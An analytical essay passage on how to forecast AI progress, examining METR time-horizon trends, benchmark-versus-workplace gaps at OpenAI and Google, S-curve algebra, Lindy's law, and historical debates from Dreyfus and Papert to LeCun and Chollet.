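A refusal to work without a tool is evidence that people find it useful, but after the first trial we can't assume they are right about how useful it is. The same is true of a survey that METR (2026) published in May. Respondents said that AI had made them about three times as fast and had raised the value of their work by a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question. They put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because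 they knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement. The reported change is in the same direction as in the experiments, but its size is doubtful.

### Benchmarks and real work inside AI companies

Benchmarks test capability more directly than usefulness, which is a noisy measure, but they can also mislead people about real work. The writer Naam argued this in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), which compared time horizons based on benchmarks with data on how researchers at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, was even further off, with ratios of 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google.

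Those ratios compare similar models. Naam also estimated that the benchmark trend implied a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which must therefore be about 12 minutes.

The horizons on the benchmark side of the comparison are not METR measurements but estimates converted from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. METR's own horizons also have wide margins of error at this level, partly because, as Cotra notes, the test set has few very long tasks and METR has had to guess how long a human would take on them more often than for shorter tasks.

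The company side rests on a different kind of measurement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, explains that an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases where the outcome was uncertain. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed a human to step in at least once. In November OpenAI published a second report, with an updated method. Its estimates of how often agents succeeded with no human help, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), were:

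| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This looks like rapid progress. Yet Naam says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A rough calculation suggests how both could be true. Take the middle of each band and assume that the odds of success fall by a constant factor whenever a task's length doubles, which is the kind of curve METR fits to its own data. From one band to the next, the odds halved in March but fell by only a little over a third in October. Extending those two curves gives these horizons:

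| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The bottom row is only approximate because it extends the curves well beyond the data, but it is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. On these numbers, the agents' 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while their 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam's choice of 80% therefore affects his conclusion about the pace of progress as well as the size of the gap. That choice is reasonable for someone who wants to leave an agent unattended, but a researcher who checks the work and can try again may care more about the 50% figure.

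The flatter curve also suggests that length now explains less of why agents fail. The type of work matters, since OpenAI put unaided success at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Some real tasks may also be impossible, or too vague for anyone to complete as asked, which is one of the objections Naam lists from his critics. If 15% of requests are like this, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are, no agent could have an 80% horizon, however capable it was.

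Another objection is that Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies in the comparison. There is little public evidence either way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam calls that irresponsible and thinks Anthropic should publish figures like OpenAI's.

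OpenAI itself cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. When people trust a tool more, they give it harder work, so its success rate can stay flat or fall even though both its capability and its usefulness have risen. OpenAI's researchers value their agents even though the agents still fail at most half-day tasks when left alone. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its staff to keep them.

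The way companies train models may also explain the gap. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer, and benchmarks favour the same kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests where a computer could not check the answer. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

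Naam is probably right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long an agent can work alone on real research. The 33-fold figure is less reliable, because it compares an inferred horizon with one estimated on a different mix of tasks. It also doesn't show that the benchmark results are false, since a model can finish a long, well-defined task and still fail at most of what a researcher needs on a given day.

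### Low earnings as evidence of missing abilities

People also infer limited capability from limited usefulness. In his December 2025 essay *Thoughts on AI progress*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why AI companies' revenue was orders of magnitude lower than the tens of trillions of dollars a year earned by knowledge workers, whose work the companies hoped to automate. He called the usual explanation, that businesses are slow to adopt new technology, "cope", an excuse for the models' missing abilities.

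Patel argued that a model as capable as a human employee would spread faster than human employees do. It could read all of a company's documents in minutes, and new copies would share whatever the first one had learned. Companies hire people all the time despite the risk of misjudging how good they are, so they would surely buy a model whose copies were all as good as the one they had tested. In an earlier essay, he had written that the main ability models lacked was learning on the job. He had spent more than a hundred hours building small LLM tools for his podcast, and found he couldn't teach a model through feedback as he could a human editor.

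Low earnings are strong evidence that AGI had not already arrived, because they would be very surprising if human-level AI were already on sale and unsurprising if important abilities were missing. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model could do a tenth of office work or a third, because slow adoption could keep earnings low in either case.

Supporters of the adoption-lag explanation can point to electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first power stations. Their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Many factories began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor and keeping the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. The larger gains came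 after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the building around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

These cases show that a technology can be valuable for decades before its value is visible in the economy. But electricity also became cheaper and computers vastly better over that time, so some of the delay came from waiting for improvements. Factories also had to reorganise to get the full benefit of electric motors, because a motor could not simply replace a steam engine with its shafts and belts. An artificial worker who really matched a human could take over an existing job with little reorganisation, which favours Patel. Adoption lag is therefore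 a good explanation for low earnings from a powerful tool, but a poor one for low earnings from a human-level worker.

OpenAI's researchers are a useful test case because they face few of the usual barriers to adoption. They know the technology and work for the company that makes it. Yet at the start of 2026, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Willison (2026) noticed that median use had been almost flat for weeks before it rose sharply in late July. His best guess was that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the earlier models' limited ability had been holding back use, as Patel's argument would predict.

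OpenAI also provides some evidence for the other side. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to EconoTimes. Usage therefore differed almost tenfold between colleagues with access to much the same models. Some of that difference must reflect different jobs, but some probably reflects skill and habits that others have yet to acquire. As OpenAI points out, the growth in these figures isn't a pure measure of ability either, because researchers also switched to more expensive models.

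A year on, Patel's diagnosis of 2025 has held up well. Agents became much more widely used after they became more capable, AI companies' revenue grew too, and even the best models of late 2026 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The Faros data on code review suggest that the adoption-lag view better explains what happens once a tool works. Neither view implied that low earnings were a sign of a plateau. Patel was very optimistic about the longer run, and some of the abilities he had found missing in 2025 improved substantially within months.

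## From past improvement to future improvement

To forecast a tool's improvement from its usefulness today, people need at least one earlier point for comparison and a reason to expect the rate of improvement to continue. Casey Newton's abandoned app and the website he built a year later provide the comparison. But they don't show why the tools improved, so on their own they give no reason to expect a similar gain in the following year.

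### METR's measurements of the slope

The best-known measurements of that slope are METR's time horizons. METR pays people to do most of its test tasks, times them, and then fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, averaged over very different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

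METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the original 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. The doubling times were:

| Models released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
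| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely tests the revision because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. The other rows show that the measured pace of improvement depends partly on the choice of tasks. The revision cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper even though the models had not changed.

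Only 31 of the revised tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. By May 2026 it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update, which added much longer tasks and put the horizon of models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week. According to Faisal, most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The update's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days in the table. That doesn't establish a slowdown, since the January revision alone moved the figures by 20 to 34 days.

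METR has too few tests of work that calls for judgment to calculate a doubling time, but there are signs of improvement. Faisal reports that a year earlier METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing AI evaluations, and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" but still did not produce a usable design.

Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-ran the analysis with allowances for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task length would. For example,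 if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and METR would be underestimating growth. ErnestScribbler needs more data from METR to test for this.

Doubling the human time also doesn't always make a task harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time but rises steadily outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, so some of the growth that followed came from crossing this easier range. That can't explain more recent growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, already had a horizon of 60 minutes,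 and Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes, which implies a doubling time of about 3.7 months.

### Combining many benchmarks

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Other benchmarks cover more subjects, but each one is useful only for a while, because at first every model fails it and before long every good model passes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

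score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α depends on how varied the benchmark's tasks are. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Because many of the models were tested on more than one benchmark, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same one, much as chess ratings can be used to compare players who have never played each other.

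Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the leading models rose steadily, by about 0.55 units a year on their scale (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Their method did not use release dates, so it did not assume the steady rise. Their scale also predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, and their conversion formula implies that these horizons double about every four months.

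In the dispute of December 2024, Gary Marcus cited a small gain by Google's Gemini 2 on one benchmark as a sign that progress was slowing. OpenAI's o1, which came out the day Newton's article appeared, scores 2.28 on the combined scale, and GPT-5, released eight months later, scores 2.65. That is a gain of about 0.55 units a year, so progress did not slow in those months.

A single number hides differences between models. Claude models, for example, did better than the scale predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues also extended their trend to October 2028 and got a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend.

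### Why early growth does not reveal the ceiling

The logistic curve, the best-known type of S-curve or sigmoid, shows why growth towards a limit can look exponential until the limit is near:

f(t) = L ÷ (1 + exp(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate, and m is the midpoint, the time when the curve reaches half its ceiling. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so we can ignore the 1:

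f(t) ≈ L·exp(−km)·exp(kt)

This is ordinary exponential growth. The ceiling and the midpoint appear only in the product L·exp(−km), so early data can reveal that product but not the ceiling or the midpoint separately. Suppose the ceiling is ten times higher and the midpoint comes ln(10)/k later. The product is then:

10L·exp(−k(m + ln(10)/k)) = 10L·exp(−km) ÷ 10 = L·exp(−km)

The two curves therefore fit the same early data. If capability doubles every four months, the delay of ln(10)/k is about 13 months, so a forecaster who can't tell whether the midpoint will come this year or next is uncertain about the ceiling by a factor of almost ten.

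The resemblance lasts a long time. If E is the value of the matching exponential, the exact logistic is E ÷ (1 + E/L). With an initial doubling time of four months, it behaves like this:

| Matching exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Time until the midpoint | Logistic is lower by | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27 months | 1% | 4.0 months |
| 10% | 13 months | 9% | 4.4 months |
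| 50% | 4 months | 33% | 6 months |
| 100% | 0 months | 50% | 8 months |

When the exponential has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic is only about 9% below it. METR's measurements are much too rough to detect a gap that small. Its interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, so the true figure could easily have been 40% lower. Measurements of several models together would reveal a slowdown sooner than a single measurement would, but probably not much before the logistic's midpoint.

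METR gives a similar reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own data: small differences in the early points lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. It also says the logistic fits poorly, but this reason is less convincing because a logistic with a ceiling far above the early data fits that data about as well as an exponential does.

If growth follows a logistic curve (an S-curve), its doubling time can only get longer. The doubling time of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, got shorter, from about seven months over the whole period since 2019 to between three and four months recently. This is good evidence against a single S-curve with a ceiling just above today's models, but almost no evidence against one with a ceiling a hundred times higher, because its doubling time would still be within about 1% of the initial value.

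### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's original time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

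Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair. They had chosen their curve to minimise squared error in minutes, while METR minimises the error in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring in minutes gives the longest horizons nearly all the weight. A 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon was 173 minutes, produces a squared error of about 300. A 50% miss on the first GPT-4, whose horizon was about five minutes on the original tasks, produces a squared error of about 7. The midpoint's position therefore depended mostly on a few models from 2025.

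A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the midpoint, so the horizons of leading models released around June 2025, roughly 90 to 110 minutes, put the ceiling at a little over three hours. Opus 4.5, which was not among the 15 models, had an estimated horizon of nearly five hours on the original tasks, though the interval included three hours. METR then measured Opus 4.6, which came out the same month as the paper, and estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, roughly four times the curve's ceiling. Even the lower end of the interval that Cotra reported was above that ceiling. The revised tasks had raised some recent models' horizons, but not nearly enough to explain a fourfold difference.

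Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, which split capability into two parts:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what an LLM can do without working through a problem step by step, and "reasoning" is the gain from training it to work that way, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. Each follows its own logistic curve, with a fitted midpoint of November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning.

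Ge and colleagues proved that the product of several logistic curves with midpoints evenly spaced over time grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint, then levels off. The total keeps rising because some techniques are still improving as others level off. This plausibly explains how techniques that each have a limit could together produce a long period of exponential growth. If this account is right, growth will continue only if new techniques keep arriving. Ge and colleagues left it to specialists to judge whether another advance as large as reasoning is likely.

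The more elaborate model agreed with METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then flattened. A logistic curve can at most double after its midpoint, so with both midpoints past, the horizon could rise less than fourfold from its June 2026 level. METR's old trend puts that level at roughly six hours, which makes the ceiling about 24 hours. METR's November figure of a work week is well above that. The exact figure is doubtful because people did not complete most of the longest tasks, but there was no sign of the predicted flattening.

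Ge and colleagues had said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They were right that the data available in February could not rule out a plateau, but their claim that the midpoint had already passed was wrong.

### Lindy's law

The failure of one S-curve doesn't show how long the growth will last. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, and thinks the best way to predict the end is to understand the process behind it. For people who don't understand the process, he recommends Lindy's law as a default, which is that a process will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

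He illustrates this with a visitor who comes across a geyser and knows nothing about geysers except the time of this one's last eruption, which is posted on a sign. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, another is very unlikely in the next hour, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the end of an enormous wait. If it was ten minutes ago, another within the hour is quite likely.

To turn this into a number, suppose that a trend has lasted a years and that the present is a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The trend will end within the next s years if that share is more than a ÷ (a + s), which has a probability of:

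P(end within s years) = 1 − a ÷ (a + s)

Alexander dates the present era of AI scaling from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%. By the same formula, the chance is 50% within seven years and 59% within ten. Lindy's law therefore supports a forecast of two more years of progress much better than one that needs another decade.

The formula assumes that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few last far longer than the rest. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what this means for AI. The formula also sets the distribution's exponent to 1. With that exponent, the median time remaining is seven years, but the average is infinite because of the few very long-lived trends. Alexander states the law in terms of how long a process continues "on average", and the average time remaining equals the time already passed only if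 the exponent is 2. The chance of an end within two years then rises from 22% to 1 − (7/9)², or 40%.

The result is even more sensitive to the start date:

| Start of the trend | Years by May 2026 | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 | 13% |
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 | 18% |
| 2019, start of the scaling era | 7 | 22% |
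| Start of 2024, faster growth in METR's data | 2.3 | 46% |
| September 2024, first reasoning model | 1.7 | 54% |

Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape. That makes 2019 hard to defend as a starting point, since METR's figures suggest that growth sped up in 2023 or 2024. But a trend can change shape by speeding up as well as by slowing down, so even the 54% is not the chance of a plateau.

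There is also little reason to think people ask how long a trend will last at a random point in it. Few people wondered in 2019 how long progress in language models would last. Many do now, because the tools have become useful and companies are spending vast sums on them. The formula underestimates the chance that a trend will end soon if booms attract the most attention near their end, and overestimates it if they attract the most attention early. Finding out which is true would require a representative sample of technological trends, including those that stopped before anyone charted them.

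Lindy's law has one strength, which is that someone who applies it at random moments in a trend's life will be right half the time, whatever the trend. The law predicts that a trend will last at least as long again as it already has, which is correct throughout the first half of the trend's life and wrong in the second. But the longer the trend has lasted, the more time the law predicts it has left, so its prediction is worst just before the end.

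Critics of exponential forecasts object that growth is known to end, so a chart that rises forever is incomplete, and readers may take it literally. They would prefer forecasters to give a rough date and level for the slowdown, with wide margins. Defenders reply that people who draw the bend usually put it too close to the present, because the data don't show where it belongs. The algebra of the logistic curve supports the defenders about curve-fitting, and Ge and colleagues made this error. But forecasters who use an exponential can still say how many years they expect it to hold, and why.

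Alexander argues that anyone who claims AI will never reach some alarming level should either present a model of AI progress or explain why they don't accept Lindy's law as the default. It is fair to ask the same of optimists. Someone who is 95% sure that rapid progress will continue for ten years also needs a model, because Alexander's default is only 41%.

### Airspeed records and solar power

The airspeed record shows how a long trend can end. According to Alexander, aircraft engines went through three or four generations, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Each improved until it reached its limits, and then a better one replaced it, much like the overlapping techniques in Ge and colleagues' model. Eventually no replacement came, and the record has stood at about 3,500 km/h since 1976. Aircraft had been getting faster for some 70 years by then, so Lindy's law would have given a 97%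 chance of at least two more years of progress.

Year after year, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* predicted that growth in solar installations was about to level off, but installations kept growing at about the same rate. Alexander gives United Nations birth rate projections as a similar case. Forecasters kept expecting the decline in birth rates to ease, but in many countries it continued.

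No one could have predicted from the shapes of the two curves which was about to flatten, but they might have been able to from the causes. Alexander points out that a good engineer could have worked out the top speed of the last type of engine, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop a faster one. Solar panels, by contrast, became cheaper as factories made more of them, and the lower prices brought in more buyers.

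For AI, the equivalent causes are computing power, money and new methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways people forecast AGI. It is a report from the research organisation RAND, mostly drafted by language models under human direction. The report concludes that trends in computing power, investment and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources that go into it, help predict progress. It warns, however, that the field has few past forecasts with known outcomes to check its methods against. Alexander reports that forecasters who study these causes think companies can keep scaling AI at the current rate for another few years. Their forecast is a better reason to expect progress in 2027 than Lindy's law, because people can check it against data centre construction and the funding available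 for it.

The faster pace since 2024 may have its own cause, which could run out sooner. One possible cause is that companies have been moving computing power into reinforcement learning, which used very little of it at first. The amount could grow much faster than total computing power only until reinforcement learning took up a large share. Progress would then slow towards its earlier rate. It might slow less if AI is speeding up its own development, as METR's study of Anthropic suggests, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

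Even without a plateau, a return to the earlier rate would change forecasts a great deal. Going from a horizon of one work week to one working year takes between five and six doublings. That would take about 20 months at the rate in METR's November update, but more than three years at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported.

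## Whether early success lies on the path to the goal

Even if time horizons keep doubling, the abilities they measure may not lead to AGI. Critics who make this point often accuse optimists of the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating an early success as proof that more progress of the same kind will eventually reach the final goal.

### Versions of the fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, said in a 1966 talk that people who get a computer to do something for the first time tend to assume that only technical work remains. He thought this was a mistake because going from nothing to a poor performance is a much smaller step than going from a poor performance to a good one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes the talk at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

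Dreyfus considered this too generous because it addresses only how hard the remaining steps are. He argued that researchers shouldn't call something even an easy first step unless they have reason to believe that further steps of the same kind would eventually reach the goal.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Melanie Mitchell (2021) lists the fallacy first among four that she thinks make people overconfident about AI. She describes it as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are claims that Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 were steps towards more general intelligence. She also repeats a comparison that Dreyfus credited to his brother Stuart, an engineer, who likened the fallacy to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

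A monkey that climbs a 30-metre tree does get closer to the moon, but only by 30 metres out of about 384,000 km. Bar-Hillel would object that nearly all of the distance remains. Dreyfus would object that the tree has a top, so climbing faster doesn't help. The monkey's height would rise smoothly until the monkey reached the top, so a rising trend can't answer Dreyfus's objection.

Some critics now use the term for a different mistake. In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson from their 2025 online course about LLMs, Bergstrom and West define it as the idea that surprisingly large recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable in the near future. Their version is mainly about how fast progress will come, a question that measurements of pace can help to settle, whereas Dreyfus was asking where progress would eventually lead.

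His version of the fallacy has this form:

1. This method has achieved something that no earlier method could.
2. The achievement is closer to the goal than anything before it.
3. So more work on this method will reach the goal.

A method's early progress toward a goal does not show that the method can reach it, unless we also assume that the method can supply everything the goal requires.

### Papert's reply

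Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Those papers had described AI as a pattern of early success followed by stagnation. Papert's tone was scathing, but he made serious arguments.

Papert said that scientists treat limited success as an indication of how to proceed, which doesn't commit them to believing they will reach their goal. He thought Dreyfus judged every project by whether it had produced intelligence, which was like judging aerodynamics researchers by whether they could fly. For example, Dreyfus had noticed that a robot took minutes to pick up a block, and he thought this was a bad sign for anything as fast as table tennis. Papert replied that the researchers had deliberately chosen a slow camera because it made their programs easier to write and change. The time needed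 to pick up a block had fallen by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper was in press.

Papert also separated the reasons a machine might fail. Some problems are beyond any finite computer, a limit he called a Turing barrier. In other cases nobody has the right theory yet, the work would cost too much, or too few talented people are available. A list of failures doesn't show which of these reasons is responsible. Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and 1960s, without asking what a computer with a million times their capacity could do.

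Papert's best example was chess. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and then he lost to one at MIT. He protested that he had only been reporting the state of the art. In 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion with the same basic approach, searching through possible sequences of moves, on hardware that could examine about 200 million positions a second. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* recounts that the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be champion within ten years. The early chess programs were on the path to the goal, but Simon's date was thirty years too early.

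Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, side with Papert and say that Dreyfus kept mistaking gaps in current knowledge for absolute limits. They argue that anyone who treats the present failures of LLMs as permanent is repeating his error. That criticism is fair when applied to his broad claims about digital computers, but his argument that explicit rules would not reproduce human intelligence held up much better. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a new edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) could present the book as history instead of one side of an ongoing debate.

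Papert was right that intelligence would take very large systems, but he too misjudged what kind. He dismissed as romantics the researchers who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Modern neural networks, which start with random connection strengths and adjust them in training, are much closer to the romantics' idea than to his.

### LeCun and the missing world model

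Yann LeCun is the best-known person now making Dreyfus's kind of argument about LLMs. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He now chairs AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to LLMs. He therefore has a financial interest in LLMs being a dead end, while the companies that sell them have the opposite interest.

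In April 2024, LeCun said that LLMs were unquestionably useful, but that on the path to human-level intelligence they were "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end" (The Next Web, *Meta's AI chief*, 2024). After founding AMI Labs, he told Gamble, whose firm invests in the company, that there is a market for today's models but that they will "absolutely" not take us to human-level intelligence (*AI for the Real World*).

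His reason is that most of what people know doesn't come from language. He estimated that a person would need around 100,000 years to read the text that goes into a leading LLM, yet a typical four-year-old has already taken in 50 times as much data, mostly by seeing and doing things. LeCun thinks that a system trained on text therefore misses how the world responds to actions. The missing part is what he calls a world model, which he defined in an April 2026 lecture covered in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In symbols, it is a function f that makes this prediction:

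next state of the world = f(current state, imagined action)

A system with a good f could try out a plan internally before acting on it. LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the results of what they do.

In 2024 LeCun named four abilities that AI systems lacked: reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. The results of 2026 count heavily against the first two, since models now finish software tasks that take people a working week and have helped to prove famous theorems. In Seoul in October 2026 he granted that LLMs excel at programming and mathematics, and attributed this to the predictable sequences involved, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). That may account for success at routine code, but it is a strained explanation for a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years.

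A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and undo the change, so it can accomplish a lot with little foresight. A robot can't undo dropping a plate. Success at programming is therefore weak evidence about work where mistakes are serious and hard to reverse, and LeCun's theory could still be right about that work.

His own evidence comes mostly from the physical world. At Davos in January 2026 he said that LLMs had succeeded because "language is easy", and pointed out that we still have no domestic robots or level-five self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere, in any conditions, without human help (Fortune, 2026). In Seoul he added that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. This is good evidence that machines learn physical skills slowly. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars since 2020, but only in areas it has prepared for and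 after a vast amount of practice. These examples are weaker evidence about LLMs, because robots also need suitable hardware and recordings of movement, which are much scarcer than text.

How much this matters depends on the goal. Ben Buchanan's definition of AGI covers only cognitive tasks, so a system could meet it without being able to load a dishwasher. LeCun dislikes the term AGI and talks instead about human-level intelligence, which for him includes dealing with the physical world. LLMs could therefore meet Buchanan's definition without reaching human-level intelligence in LeCun's sense.

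It also depends on what counts as an LLM. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Mitchell quotes them in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* and adds that ChatGPT and similar programs, after their extra training, are not simply language models. Many current models also learn from images and from trial and error on tasks. LeCun and Browning could therefore be right about pure text prediction, and that might not tell us much about current products. If a future model that also learns from video and predicts the results of its actions did approximate human intelligence, LeCun could say he was right about world models, while his opponents could say an LLM had succeeded. They would need to agree beforehand which changes would make it a different method.

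### Chollet and familiar tasks

François Chollet, an AI researcher, makes the objection that bears most directly on usefulness. He called LLMs a big curve fit to a very large dataset, working by memorisation and interpolation, in a February 2024 statement reproduced in Willison (2024). He thought they could be tremendously useful for automating a known task that matches their training data, but that a system doesn't need intelligence to be useful across known, fixed scenarios. He thought they lacked the ability to adapt to novelty.

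If most paid work consists of familiar tasks, a tool will be valuable whether it can adapt to new tasks or only interpolate between its training examples. Its usefulness is then about equally likely under either hypothesis, so a company's satisfaction with its customer-service chatbot is almost no evidence about progress toward AGI. Usefulness on unfamiliar tasks is much better evidence, because a system that only interpolates should fail at them.

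Chollet had designed a test of this in 2019. His ARC puzzles show a few examples of coloured grids changing according to a hidden rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5%. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason step by step, scored 76% within the test's spending limit. Chollet accepted this as a real advance in adapting to new tasks, though he did not consider o3 to be AGI and later published harder versions of the test.

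The mathematical results of 2026 go further, because the solution to an open problem can't be in the training data. If the proofs count as interpolation because they combine known ideas in new ways, then so does much of what human mathematicians do. Chollet's description fits the models of early 2024 better than it fits the best models now. His point about familiar tasks doesn't depend on that description, and it still applies to a chatbot that answers the same forty questions every day.

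### The obstacle that Bergstrom and West predicted

Bergstrom and West opened their lesson with a mocking list of things that LLMs supposedly couldn't do yet but would soon do better, starting with mathematics. They expected LLMs to improve somewhat, then run into serious trouble as human-written text ran out and models began to train on each other's output. They compared this problem, which researchers call model collapse, to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy a hundred times until only static is left.

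No such collapse had halted progress by the end of 2026, and mathematics was one of the areas where models improved most. One likely reason is that when a model practises on problems with checkable answers, a program can reject the wrong attempts, so the model learns from the better part of its own output. This protection is weaker for essays or advice, where no program can reliably tell good from bad, and Bergstrom and West may yet prove right about those.

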